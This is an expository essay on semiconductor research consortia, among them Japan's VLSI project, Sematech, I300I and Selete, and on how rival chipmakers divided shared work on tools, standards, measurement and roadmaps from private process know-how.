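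According to Sigurdson, some company insiders argued that the project benefited only the equipment makers, and that the companies took part because they were unwilling to turn down the money. The joint laboratory's researchers had little support from their companies' business departments. The project also concentrated on making memory chips and neglected software and microprocessors.

The budget supports part of this view, since the companies did most of the project's work in their own laboratories. Tarui himself credits Japan's later gains in market share to the companies' manufacturing know-how as well as to the joint laboratory's machines. Sakakibara considered the joint laboratory the most important reason for the project's success, because it was the one place where engineers from rival firms exchanged information freely. But he relied heavily on participants and had no similar project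 without a joint laboratory to compare it with.

The benefits were probably uneven. Tanimitsu, who had worked at Mitsubishi Electric, found that the company's participants all called the project a success. Mitsubishi was regarded as one of the technically weaker members, and its engineers eagerly learned from the others. Toshiba gained through Yoshiyuki Takeishi, who led a lithography team at the joint laboratory. He returned to Toshiba after two years, set up a VLSI laboratory there and helped the company reach the one-megabit generation ahead of its rivals. It is hard to tell how much of this lead came from the joint laboratory and how much from Toshiba's later work.

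The joint laboratory was most useful for work on the machines and wafers that every member needed. The companies' own laboratories used these to make memory chips, as Tarui's rule intended. The insiders' complaint is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that sharing made Japan's chip industry successful than to the rule.

### Later consortia and the limits of the rule

By Tarui's count, 16 years passed before the ministry ran another project on semiconductor devices. He blames American hostility, which also helped bring about Sematech. From 1996 Japan set up many new consortia. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, says they mirrored the VLSI project's strategy. The first phase of one of them, ASET, produced 246 patent applications but, he writes, "received little appreciation". The results were meant mainly to improve chipmaking equipment, but the equipment makers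 had no direct part in running the research.

Fujimura attributes the later consortia's troubles mainly to a change in the technology. In the 1970s the lithography machine almost entirely determined how fine a pattern a chipmaker could print, so the VLSI project's members could improve the machine together without discussing how it affected the rest of their processes. By the 1990s the steps in making a chip depended much more on one another.

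To make copper wiring, a chipmaker cuts tiny trenches in an insulating layer, fills them with copper and polishes away the excess. The copper and the insulator differ in stiffness, but they have to wear down at the same speed or the surface will be uneven. To achieve this, engineers need to know about the polishing machine, the insulator and the chip's wiring. Even basic research on copper wiring therefore requires companies to reveal some of the know-how that Tarui's rule let them keep to themselves.

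The companies also had less in common than in 1976, when all five wanted to make a large memory chip, a standard product that customers chose on price and reliability. By the early 2000s many Japanese companies had left that business. Hitachi and NEC had merged their memory operations, Hitachi and Mitsubishi had formed a company for logic and specialised memory chips, and Toshiba was working with Sony on chips for the PlayStation.

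Three consortia of this period worked at different distances from the market. MIRAI studied materials for chips at least two generations ahead. Selete, which began by evaluating equipment for larger wafers, developed processes for the next generation, and ASPLA worked on the current one. Fujimura found that companies were less reluctant to exchange information in MIRAI, as the distance test predicts. Most device makers in Selete or ASPLA ran their own next-generation projects in parallel. He summed up their attitude with a comment he had heard: "Really necessary and important technology will not be developed by Selete or ASPLA".

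An engineer at Selete told him that leading companies had more advanced processes of their own and would use Selete's only if their own failed, while second-tier companies would use Selete's anyway. The leading companies' private projects are better evidence against the later consortia than the decline of Japan's chip industry, which also faced strong competition from Korea and Taiwan.

MIRAI was supposed to choose new insulating materials, and Selete was supposed to design transistors that used them. But the choice of material and the design of the transistor depend on each other, so the two consortia ended up doing almost the same research. Although they worked in the same building, they learned of each other's results mainly at open seminars and conferences.

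Fujimura thought imec handled this better because it lets members do private work alongside shared research. An equipment maker can test a new machine there on an experimental wafer that only its own staff and imec's will see. The equipment maker's staff run the wafer through the new machine, and imec's staff carry out all the other steps using the centre's standard process. The company can then show chipmakers how well the machine works without revealing how it got the results.

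## Sematech's move from shared processes to shared tools

American chipmakers founded Sematech partly in answer to Japan's VLSI project, but they began much closer to the product than Japan's joint laboratory had. They built a chip factory where they planned to develop a complete manufacturing process together. In 1989 they shifted their joint work to the machines they all bought from outside suppliers, and largely left each company to develop its own process.

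Fourteen companies, including AT&T, IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, set up Sematech in August 1987. The consortium had about $200 million a year to spend. Its members had to provide at least half, and the Defense Department gave $100 million in each of the first two years. GAO, the federal government's auditor, reviewed the consortium regularly, starting with *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989).

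The Defense Department worried about relying on Japan for chips. One of its task forces compared 25 semiconductor products and processes, and found Japanese companies ahead in 12 and American ones ahead in 5. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought American companies designed good devices but manufactured them badly. In the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), he recalled that American factories got 80–90% of their wafers to the end of the production line, compared with 98% in Japan. Even with the same machines, Japanese factories processed two to three times as many wafers in a given time.

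Much of Japan's lead therefore lay in how its companies used their machines. American companies would want to keep that kind of knowledge from one another.

Sematech planned first to make chips with circuit lines 0.8 micrometres wide, then to match Japan at 0.5 micrometres and overtake it at 0.35.

### A factory with borrowed recipes

Sematech's founders planned to spend more than 80% of the budget in-house, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). They wanted to build a factory in Austin, Texas, use it to demonstrate advanced manufacturing, and work there with selected suppliers on better machines.

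Sematech had no time to develop a process recipe for its factory, so it borrowed one from AT&T and one from IBM, both members, for different kinds of memory chip. AT&T also supplied partly finished wafers and sent engineers from two of its plants. Sematech finished the first chips made entirely in Austin on 27 March 1989, three days early.

Sematech's factory worked, but its member companies could learn only a limited amount from it. Sematech's chief operating officer told GAO that members would not benefit if the consortium raised the yield of AT&T's chip any further. AT&T considered the process proprietary, so Sematech could not give the other members data on how wafers moved through it. For IBM's chip, Sematech decided to make only the later layers, which connect the transistors. One of its directors said that Sematech lacked the resources for everything in the plan and that some of the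 work would not have benefited members.

AT&T's caution was understandable because Sematech's members accounted for about 80% of American chipmaking capacity. A company that shared its recipe with the consortium would have shared it with most of its domestic competitors.

Moore recalled that some members expected Sematech to give them next-generation technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. Sematech could satisfy the first group only if another member handed over its best process. The planners also discovered that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, which would have cost far more.

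Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, conclude that the main obstacle was members' reluctance to share process technologies critical to their success in the market.

The members were much more willing to share the design of the factory building. In November 1988 Sematech gave each of them the complete plans for its clean room, the dust-free area where a factory processes wafers. More than 200 people attended a three-day workshop on it, and Sematech later answered 194 of their questions in writing. Six members planned to copy the design in new or existing factories. Clean rooms are just as close to production as recipes, but chipmakers hire outside contractors to build them, and those contractors also work for competitors.

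### Turning to the suppliers

Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, dates the shift to February 1989. An internal study had found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. At that rate, many suppliers might not survive. Sematech cut its spending on manufacturing processes and dropped its work on testing, assembling and packaging finished chips. By 1991, about 48% of its budget went to research outside Austin, mostly through contracts with suppliers, and by 1992 Sematech's own factory was using only about 60% of its capacity.

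In explaining the change, GAO stresses the suppliers' decline, while Ham and colleagues stress the members' secrecy. Sematech's chief operating officer said at the time that making wafers from beginning to end duplicated what members already did. These explanations are compatible. Secrecy and duplication made the shared factory less useful, and helping the struggling suppliers was an obvious alternative use for the money.

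GAO argued that if Sematech had studied suppliers more carefully at the start, it could have funded the critical projects sooner and might have built a cheaper factory, designed to test individual machines instead of running a whole production line. Sematech's officials replied that a consortium has to be flexible, and cited the 1989 change as an example. GAO's criticism seems fair about the suppliers, but studying them would not have revealed how AT&T felt about its recipe.

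Sematech's membership remained horizontal, since its members still sold competing chips, but most of its new research was vertical, done with suppliers. Rivals paid jointly for work that each might otherwise have done separately with the same supplier, an arrangement that passes the supplier test.

The new work was no further from the market than the old. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of Sematech's research money supported projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a study of Sematech's lessons for later policy, reports that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which oversaw the federal grant, was uneasy that equipment development was displacing longer-term research. When DARPA proposed in 1992 to fund individual projects instead of the consortium, Sematech's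 officials objected that this would favour research ten or more years from use.

So the members solved their problem by choosing a different subject, without having to retreat to basic science as Tarui had. Randy Goodall, a Sematech strategist, later said that the first challenge in managing a consortium is agreeing where the precompetitive boundary lies. In Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*, he described collaboration as most mature when partners use what they have learned together to improve current production. This suggests that closeness to the product is not what stops rivals from sharing.

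Sematech continued some work on shared processes. In May 1989 it hired Hewlett-Packard, a member, to design the test devices for the second stage. This time it planned to give every member the resulting technology, including the process data that AT&T had withheld. Hewlett-Packard was designing the devices for common use, so no member had to reveal how it made a chip it sold.

Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) judged in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* that Sematech's original aim of developing next-generation manufacturing technology had proved hard to achieve. Its new aims of developing generic technology and strengthening the equipment industry were more modest but produced significant, tangible results.

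### One machine from request to sale

If Sematech's members needed a better etching machine, their engineers would first agree on what it must do. Sematech had 14 technical advisory boards, on subjects such as lithography, metrology and plasma processing, which typically met four times a year. It worked with equipment suppliers to agree on performance targets. A target might specify how evenly the machine must etch a wafer, or how long it must run between breakdowns. Members could agree on such figures without telling one another which chips they planned to make.

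Sematech then negotiated contracts with suppliers. By September 1989 it had awarded eight under its programme for developing new machines and three under its programme for improving existing ones. In many cases the supplier paid part of the cost.

Suppliers then installed their machines in part of Sematech's factory for testing, because most American suppliers were small businesses with annual sales below $10 million and typically could not afford a clean room. Sematech's engineers measured how each machine behaved and whether it met the specification. The consortium had originally expected to test machines in a complete production line, but later relied on *short-loop testing*, in which engineers test a machine individually and use computer models to simulate its place in the line. CSIS reports that this was as accurate as testing in a complete line and 25% quicker. Short-loop testing must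 also have reduced the need for any firm's full recipe.

Finally, the supplier sells the machine, first to members and then to everyone else. Each buyer still has to find the settings that suit its own chips.

| Step | What the companies share | What they can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the requirement | The performance that members need | Each member's chip designs and recipes |
| Contract | The cost, often with the supplier | Details of the supplier's design |
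| Testing | How well the machine performs | Any invention the supplier owns; each member's own process |
| Sale | The finished machine | The settings each buyer uses for its products |

Every member that used the results learned whether the machine worked, and the supplier learned what its largest customers wanted. The shared effort stopped where a chipmaker could start to gain an advantage over the others.

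GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) found that two Sematech projects with principal American suppliers were behind schedule, and that the suppliers' commercial prospects were unclear. In CSIS's view, Sematech's biggest failure was a $75 million investment in GCA, an American maker of steppers that closed despite the funding. Sharing the cost of a machine limits what each member loses if it fails, but it also lets a consortium bet much more on one company than any member might have alone.

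### Suppliers had secrets too

Vertical collaboration can require a company to reveal a great deal. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, a government body, argued in *A Report to Congress* that chipmakers and suppliers needed to share proprietary equipment designs, chip designs and marketing strategies. In June 1990 Sematech's members approved guidelines called Partnering for Total Quality. They promised to tell their main suppliers about their strategic plans and to give them more information about how the suppliers' machines performed over long periods in the factory, including recurring faults.

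A chipmaker would be unlikely to tell a rival such things, but a supplier that sells to several chipmakers might pass what it learns from one to another, as suppliers' technicians did at the steel minimills. The guidelines therefore required members to trust their suppliers, which few had done before. GAO described the traditional relationship as adversarial.

Suppliers also competed with one another and worried that their proprietary information would leak if they worked at Sematech. According to Ham and colleagues, the consortium responded by moving most of its equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites. The supplier generally owned any intellectual property from the work. Sematech obtained 89 patents between 1989 and 1996, but it came to put less emphasis on owning the results of supplier projects.

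After Sematech turned to tools, its fourteen chipmakers no longer had to show each other their recipes, but rival toolmakers had to be sure that a shared laboratory would not expose their designs. This problem was easier to solve than the one between chipmakers, who could not have developed a process together while being kept apart. Sematech could separate competing toolmakers and still give its members what they wanted.

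Suppliers had their own organisation, SEMI/Sematech, founded in September 1987. Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control* describes it as an independent body that linked American-owned suppliers with chipmakers. It had 138 members in 1992 and one vote on Sematech's board. GAO interviewed executives from 26 of these suppliers, and 23 said that relations with Sematech's members had improved since the guidelines. The executives had a reason to give a favourable answer, because Sematech was paying for suppliers' research, but they also knew first-hand how their customers treated them.

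### Who chose the projects

Sematech's board, drawn mainly from its members, set general policy and appointed the chief executive. An executive technical board set research priorities, and specialist boards advised on particular projects. DARPA attended board meetings but had no vote, and Congress had limited the Defense Department's power to change the research programme.

DARPA still had some influence because it controlled the money. Before signing an agreement in May 1988, it got Sematech to commit to spending at least 20% of its budget on outside research. It also made the consortium write a more detailed plan. The members themselves turned to suppliers several months later.

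GAO thought companies should lead because they knew their own weaknesses and were paying at least half the cost. But Benzmiller, who interviewed several of the people involved, concluded that the government received no tangible technological return on its investment because it could not direct research towards its own priorities, such as chips designed for particular uses and advanced lithography. He still credited DARPA with helping Sematech achieve its commercial aims.

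Both are right about the effect of the rule. Rivals who choose projects together will choose work that is useful to all of them and gives none an advantage. They have no particular reason to choose what the public most needs.

Companies also tried to steer projects towards their own interests. CSIS reports that some engineers on loan to Sematech promoted their employers' pet projects that had little to do with the consortium's strategy. Sematech set up an investment council with published guidelines to stop managers from competing for contracts. It also cut its active projects from about 60 in 1990 to 37 in 1992, and aimed for about 20 in 1993.

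### What engineers on loan could say

By September 1989, member companies had lent Sematech 181 engineers and managers, about half the total in its operating divisions. They usually stayed for two years and then took what they had learned back to their employers. Each member had signed an agreement on how to handle proprietary information. New legislation allowed the companies to discuss matters related to Sematech. Moore said fear of antitrust law had previously prevented such discussions except at certain conferences.

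These rules did not cover what an engineer should say when a competitor asked how her company had fixed a fault. Some employers gave their own instructions, such as the order Spencer recalled to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." If every company's engineers had followed that order, they would have shared nothing with one another.

CSIS says that the engineers typically brought their companies' best practices with them, and that Sematech adopted many of these. Several members told GAO that the chance to discuss manufacturing problems was among Sematech's most important contributions. In many cases they found that they were protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar faults. A secret that every rival already knows gives no one an advantage, but each company knows only its own secrets and can't tell which ones its rivals share until someone discloses them. This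 makes it hard to draw the line between precompetitive and competitive research in advance.

Sematech partly got round the problem with *blind benchmarking*. Members submitted about 50 measures of their performance, and the consortium circulated the figures without names. Each company could recognise its own results and see how far it lagged behind the best, but not how its rivals had done better. One discovered that it was paying more for electricity than any other member and used the data to negotiate a lower rate.

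Sematech also had a rule that it would not permanently hire an engineer on loan from a member company unless the company consented, because members would otherwise have been reluctant to send their best people. Spencer told the Institute of Medicine that the engineers needed a promotion, bonus or other recognition when they returned. Companies that gave no such recognition tended to lose them to competitors, who could then learn far more from them than anyone had shared at Sematech in Austin.

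### Selling the improved machines to rivals

Sematech's early contracts gave members the exclusive right to buy a new or improved machine for one year. In 1991 the consortium weakened this to a right to order and receive the machine first. Once the machine was ready for market, the supplier could sell it to anyone, including the members' Japanese competitors.

One objection is that American companies and taxpayers were paying to equip the firms they had set out to beat. Japan's VLSI project had faced a similar problem when Nikon and Canon sold steppers to its members' competitors. Moore's figures strengthen the objection because Japanese factories had been getting more out of the same machines. If Japanese factories still were, a better American machine might help them more than it helped its sponsors.

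American suppliers could not survive on their American customers alone. Japan bought 42% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991. A supplier shut out of that market for a year would have had less money to develop its next machine, and a foreign toolmaker might have established itself there in the meantime. Members would then have had to buy more of their equipment abroad. Sematech had turned to suppliers because its members were in danger of losing access to critical tools, and a year's advantage over Japan would have done little to help them if the American supplier then went out of business.

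Members may not have given up much, either. Intel and IBM had each led the industry in a move to larger wafers, and had subsidised the new machines in return for using them first. Representatives of both companies told Ham and colleagues that the costs had outweighed the benefits. The new machines were unreliable or slow to reach full production, so the companies that went first spent much of their head start fixing them.

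This reply is persuasive from the members' point of view. A chipmaker that fears dependence on foreign toolmakers can gain from a healthy domestic supplier even if its rivals buy the same machines. The reply is less persuasive as a case for federal money. GAO thought Sematech might well create jobs in the $10 billion equipment industry, but found its effect on employment in the $60 billion chip industry harder to assess. Several members were already working with foreign competitors by then. Texas Instruments was developing memory chips with Hitachi, and IBM with Toshiba and Siemens.

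Opening sales to everyone also gave outsiders less reason to join. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned that companies would take a free ride unless Sematech gave its members specific competitive benefits. Executives at ten American chipmakers that had not joined generally told GAO that their companies had benefited only slightly, if at all. But these were mainly small companies that could not afford the minimum fee of $1 million a year, and their answers are little evidence of how much large Japanese chipmakers gained.

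Sematech kept some advantages for its original members even after its federal funding ended in 1996 and it admitted European, Korean and Taiwanese companies to a new subsidiary. The new companies needed written permission to use unpublished data that the original members had produced with federal help. The subsidiary had no Japanese members.

By July 1992, GAO had found that Sematech was on schedule to show by the end of the year that it could make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment. Its original mission had been to restore American leadership in manufacturing by then. Members expected to match Japan in equipment, but VLSI Research thought Japanese companies would still make chips more cheaply because a higher share of their chips worked.

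## Standards, measurement and roadmaps

Sematech's members could share a machine because each still had to find its own settings for it. They had even less to lose by agreeing on the diameter of a wafer, the way to measure a line, or the year everyone would need a better machine, because a private version of any of these is worth very little. A chipmaker that uses its own wafer size must pay suppliers to build machines that nobody else will buy. One that counts defects its own way will struggle to persuade a wafer maker that a batch is bad. In von Hippel's terms, the extra profit from exclusivity (ΔR) is close to zero and may be negative.

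### Wafers and the machines that handle them

Silicon wafers had more than 2,000 specifications in the early 1970s. SEMI, a trade association founded by equipment makers in 1970, launched a standards programme in 1973, starting with wafer diameter. By 1975 about 80% of wafers met its standard. Volunteers from suppliers and chipmakers write the standards in SEMI's committees, and SEMI published the 1,000th in 2019, according to I-Connect007's *1,000th SEMI Industry Standard Marks 40+ Years of Microelectronics Innovation* (2019).

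Some of the standards cover how wafers reach a machine. Workers or robots move wafers around a factory in a box called a *carrier* and set it on a *load port*, a shelf on the front of each machine. A standard can fix the shape of the shelf so that any carrier fits, without affecting what the machine does to the wafer, which depends on the company's recipe.

Chipmakers never agreed on a carrier for 200 mm wafers. Ham and colleagues report that ten carrier systems came into use, so a chipmaker had to develop custom connections or buy from fewer suppliers.

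According to CSIS, Sematech brought together engineers from its member companies to develop a common framework that would let different suppliers' factory software work together. It then put the framework online and trained independent suppliers to use it.

### The width of a line and the number of defects

Two instruments can give different readings even when their operators follow the same written standard, so engineers also need an object whose size they all accept, called a *reference material*.

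An atomic force microscope, for example, measures a line by tracing a fine probe over it, and the probe's own width adds to the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the microscope reads 140 nanometres (nm, or billionths of a metre) for a reference line that engineers know to be 100 nm wide. The probe must have added 40 nm, so if the microscope then reads 130 nm for a line on a production wafer, that line is 90 nm wide. Any error in the accepted width of the reference line would carry over into every later measurement.

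The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, makes reference lines from crystalline silicon, whose atoms lie in evenly spaced planes. *RM 8111* (Cresswell, Guthrie and colleagues, 2006) describes how NIST counted the planes across sample lines with an electron microscope and used an atomic force microscope to extend the result to other lines. According to NIST's *Reference Measurement System Using Critical Dimension Atomic Force Microscopy (CD-AFM)*, these lines reduced the uncertainty of linewidth measurements from 5 nm to 1 nm, or from nearly 6% to about 1% of the width of a 90 nm line.

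Dixson, Ng and colleagues report in *Progress on CD-AFM tip width calibration standards* that NIST supplied Sematech's member companies with lines 50 to 240 nm wide. A company could check its microscope against one of these lines and then measure a secret transistor without showing the reading to NIST or any rival.

The number of defects counted on a wafer depends partly on how small a defect the inspection machine can detect. The machine sweeps a laser over a bare wafer and records the light that particles scatter. On the same wafer, one machine might find 20 particles and a more sensitive one 35. To make the counts comparable, engineers deposit tiny plastic spheres of known size on a clean wafer and calibrate each machine against them. *Selection of Calibration Particles for Scanning Surface Inspection Systems*, by Mulholland, Bryner and colleagues, describes a joint project in which Sematech,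 NIST and the company VLSI Standards set out to measure ten batches of spheres, from 70 to 900 nm across.

Companies also have to agree on what counts as a mistake. The standards organisation ASTM (1996) defined a *false count* as a signal that comes from the instrument rather than from anything on or near the wafer.

A wafer maker and its customer can agree on a defect count while both misjudge the defects. In its practice M53, SEMI treats the calibration spheres as a reference for scattered light, not for size, so a machine may report a scratch as a 100 nm particle if the scratch scatters as much light as a 100 nm sphere. The two firms' agreement is still enough to settle whether a batch meets the contract.

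Companies still do this work together, even across rival countries. SEMI reports that one of its committees met in April 2026 with participants from China, Japan, Europe and North America and dealt with a revised guide to defects in wafers of silicon carbide, another chip material.

*Economic Impact of Measurement in the Semiconductor Industry* (Gallaher, Rowe and colleagues, 2007), a study that NIST commissioned, found that chipmakers were testing fewer of the materials they bought and instead requiring suppliers to trace their measurements back to NIST or, in some cases, its Japanese equivalent. According to a summary in Quality Digest (2008), the study estimated that $12 billion spent on better measurement from 1996 to 2006 would save more than $51 billion in scrap and rework by 2011. But the study compared the real industry with a hypothetical one that had kept its old methods throughout.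 Chipmakers would surely have improved their measurements somewhat without sharing anything, so the estimate is better evidence of the value of measuring well than of the value of doing it together.

### A dated list of needs

A *roadmap* is a published, dated list of the technical requirements an industry expects to meet. According to Gallaher and colleagues, the American chip industry set out its goals at a workshop in Colorado in November 1992, where more than 200 experts from companies, government and research consortia looked 15 years ahead. A revised version, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, followed in 1994. Its main goal was to keep up with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the roadmap became international.

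Companies could agree on such a list because it left out what they competed over. An entry might state that factories would need to measure lines to within 2 nm by a certain year, without naming the instrument or the chips. A NIST (1991) review of chipmakers' measurement needs had also left out how to meet them, largely because no single organisation could do all the necessary research in time.

The roadmap's dates helped suppliers and public laboratories decide what to work on. Quality Digest quotes Richard Allen, a NIST researcher, as saying that his team had "caught up to the semiconductor industry roadmap" with its new reference lines. Chipmakers also continued their own research. Gallaher and colleagues note that many members of the industry's associations ran internal programmes alongside the joint ones.

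### The move to 300 mm wafers

In the late 1990s chipmakers used all three kinds of agreement to prepare for larger wafers. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one but can hold about 2.5 times as many chips because it wastes less space at the edge. In *The I300I/J300 Joint Guidance Agreement*, Myers (1997), the president of SEMI, expected the change to cut the cost of making chips by as much as 20 to 30%. He put the cost to equipment and materials suppliers at more than $14 billion.

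Intel and IBM had led earlier moves to larger wafers, and after their experience no company volunteered to lead the move to 300 mm. In late 1995 Sematech set up a subsidiary, the International 300 mm Initiative (I300I), with chipmakers from four regions. Japan's largest chipmakers formed Selete a few months later. Ham and colleagues describe how the two consortia differed.

| | I300I | Selete |
|---|---|---|
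| Founding members | 13 chipmakers from the US, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan | 10 Japanese chipmakers |
| Yearly budget | About $24 million | About $56 million |
| Main test sites | Suppliers' own sites and a clean room in Austin | A central clean room at a Hitachi laboratory |
| What engineers tested | Single process steps | Short sequences of steps, using a full recipe |
| Who paid for test wafers | Suppliers paid 80%, I300I 20% | Selete |
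| Who improved the machines | Suppliers, who owned the results | Suppliers and Selete, which expected to own some patents jointly |

I300I's engineers first checked whether a machine was ready for a full test. They then measured how well it processed wafers, how many it handled in an hour, how long it ran between failures and what it would cost to own. Machines that were mature enough also ran a "marathon" to test their reliability. This could use 1,000 wafers at about $1,000 each, so excluding unready machines saved a lot of money. *300 mm Moves into the Next Century* (Bakashi, Youngson and Goodall, 1999), an account by I300I's own staff, reports that the consortium ran 64 demonstrations from the start of 1997. Of the 36 machines that qualified as advanced prototypes, four failed the marathon.

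The chipmakers published what they wanted from suppliers. In July 1997, I300I and J300, a liaison group of Japanese industry bodies, released 33 pages of joint guidance on behalf of 23 chip companies, according to Semiconductor Digest's *One book for 300 mm* (1997). The companies accepted two kinds of carrier, an open cassette and a closed pod with a door at the front. I300I also posted its performance targets for 24 types of machine on its website, according to Semiconductor Digest's *I300I guides 300 mm transition*. By the time I300I closed in June 1999, it had published nearly 1,000 pages of guidelines.

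Sharing test results proved much harder. By June 1998 I300I and Selete had agreed on targets for 15 tools for making 250 nm features and another 17 for 180 nm. But they took two years to reach even partial agreement on a joint reliability test, although each test cost around $1 million and running it once would have saved them money. Ham and colleagues point out that the two consortia tested machines somewhat differently. If two groups test in different ways, neither can rely on the other's finding that a machine runs for 500 hours between failures, even if both have agreed on that target.

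### What each chipmaker did alone

The joint guidance let each chipmaker choose its carrier and transport system and decide how to balance equipment costs against output. Japanese companies seem to have used that freedom. In National Academies Press' *Current Japanese Partnerships*, Yoichi Unno of the Japanese chip industry's think tank describes a survey in which only 60% of managers at Selete's client companies rated the automated systems for moving wafers acceptable. He suspected that many companies had different policies on these systems.

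Each chipmaker also developed its own recipes and products for the new wafers and decided when to build its factories. Texas Instruments built a factory that stood empty in 1998 because some of the machines were not ready. Siemens and Motorola, both members of I300I, started their own joint venture and had announced by mid-1999 that they were making 64-megabit memory chips on 300 mm wafers. George Lee, who directed SEMI's 300 mm programme, thought the spirit of cooperation "will and should change once the real competition begins".

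### Whom a standard favours

A standard can suit one company's product better than another's. Asyst, an American company, made closed pods and the openings they fit into. Its project manager, who was working with Sematech, told Semiconductor Digest that the narrower choice of carriers had made things "a world easier". Open cassettes were still formally an option, but Semiconductor Digest expected chipmakers to rarely use them because eight Japanese companies already planned to use pods.

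Asyst clearly benefited, but this does not show that the company influenced the decision. Other companies could make pods too, and the guidance required carriers and load ports from any mix of suppliers to work together. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *300mm Standardization Activities* credits the standards with widening chipmakers' choice of suppliers and reducing suppliers' costs.

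Toolmakers had a more general reason to worry. Ham and colleagues note that buyers typically favor standards more than suppliers do, since suppliers prefer their products to differ. A common load port saves a toolmaker from designing several versions, but it also makes it easier for customers to switch to a competitor's machine. The chipmakers wrote the requirements for 300 mm machines, while the suppliers working with I300I paid almost all the development costs.

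Even among chipmakers, standard machines suited some companies better than others. When the Japanese companies declined to join I300I in 1995, the head of their think tank cited distance, language and different manufacturing philosophies. He wrote that a few leading Japanese companies still believed they needed unique production equipment to distinguish their products. Standard machines would take away that advantage but would not hurt a company that relied on its chip designs.

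An industry can also settle on a poor standard and find it too expensive to change. Japanese executives argued that having two consortia, I300I and Selete, was good for the equipment industry, and Ham and colleagues add that it might in theory prevent such lock-in. That protection weakened as the two consortia agreed on more shared requirements.

### Whether a roadmap sets the pace

Rivals who agree on a roadmap know roughly when the others expect to move. The worry, as with the carmakers' pollution programme, is that nobody needs to hurry if everyone keeps to the dates. Participants in the semiconductor roadmap even made a common pace, Moore's law, their main goal.

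But chipmakers did not slow down to match their plans. I300I began testing machines for 250 nm features in 1997 and moved to 180 nm in 1998. By 1999 its staff expected some of the new factories to open at 130 nm, which would require different machines from those it had tested. Gallaher and colleagues report that the number of transistors possible on a logic chip rose from 3.1 million in 1994 to 1.7 billion in 2005, which works out to doubling about every 15 months, much faster than the two years in Moore's law. The comparison covers only the largest chips, and nobody knows how fast companies would have moved without a roadmap, but it gives no sign of an agreement to delay.

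The 300 mm timetable caused the opposite problem. In November 1997 chipmakers predicted seven pilot lines in 1998 and large-scale production in 2000. When Ham and colleagues wrote in 1998, no pilot line was running and chipmakers did not expect large-scale production until 2002. The chip market had slumped, and features had shrunk faster than expected, so chipmakers could fit more chips on each 200 mm wafer and had less need for larger wafers.

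Suppliers suffered most, and those that had met the original dates, often spending $25 million or more on each machine, were worse off than those that had ignored those dates. Bakashi and colleagues add that machines that could handle both wafer sizes had seemed unnecessary while everyone thought the move was imminent. I300I's members lost relatively little because they had left the development costs to their suppliers, but Selete's members were still paying for a full clean room they did not yet need.

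Ham and colleagues conclude that an industry-wide plan can increase risk because many companies rely on the same forecast. A single leader such as Intel or IBM could have misjudged the timing just as badly, but fewer suppliers would probably have followed it.

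## What chipmakers kept private, and whether sharing the rest paid

Sematech's members did about nine-tenths of their research outside the consortium. Each member paid Sematech 1% of its chip sales, up to $15 million a year, while members spent about 10% of sales on research in all (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). Sematech placed no limits on that outside research, and its by-laws barred it from selling chips.

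Chip designs and plans for particular customers fail all four tests for sharing. They are close to the product, a rival can't easily work them out in advance, and no common supplier sells them. Chipmakers also don't share the loss when one of them misses an order, because a competitor usually gets it.

Process recipes and yields are a harder case, because chipmakers used the same suppliers' machines and often struggled with the same faults. But a company that raises its yield first has lower costs until its rivals catch up. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that up to 90% of a new chip's output may be faulty at first, and less than 10% later. It cites an OECD estimate that yield accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making a 64-kilobit memory chip in 1982.

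How quickly rivals catch up depends partly on whether companies can transfer what they know. IBM's engineers in Burlington and Sindelfingen regularly compared the causes of faulty 64-kilobit chips, and yields rose at both plants. But even a willing company cannot share everything. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it, and is lost when the company moves the process elsewhere. It also found that yields improve because companies deliberately work on them, not simply because they make more chips, so a firm that shared its process would be giving away the results of work it had paid for.

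### Measuring what rivals learn from each other

In a 1994 study, Irwin and Klenow tried to measure how much production knowledge reaches other firms. They used quarterly prices and shipments from 1974 to 1992 for seven generations of memory chip, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits, made by 32 firms. On average, a firm's unit cost fell by 20% each time its experience doubled.

They had no figures for any firm's costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. They assumed, as in the earlier model of leaking research, that each firm chooses its output taking its rivals' output as fixed. A firm's cost is then

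c = p(1 − s/1.8)

Here p is the market price, s is the firm's market share, and 1.8 is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. At a price of $10, a firm with 18% of the market must have a cost of $9.00, and one with 9% must have a cost of $9.50. (Strictly, c is the cost of one more chip minus the future savings from the experience of making it.)

To separate a firm's own learning from what it picked up from others, Irwin and Klenow defined its experience as

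own past output + α × (past output of other firms in its country) + γ × (past output of foreign firms)

If firms learned only from their own production, α and γ would both be 0, and each firm's costs would follow its own output. If firms shared all their knowledge, both would be 1, every firm would have the same experience, and differences in output would not explain differences in costs. The best-fitting values averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ. A firm therefore learned about three times as much from making one more chip as from a rival making one, whether at home or abroad.

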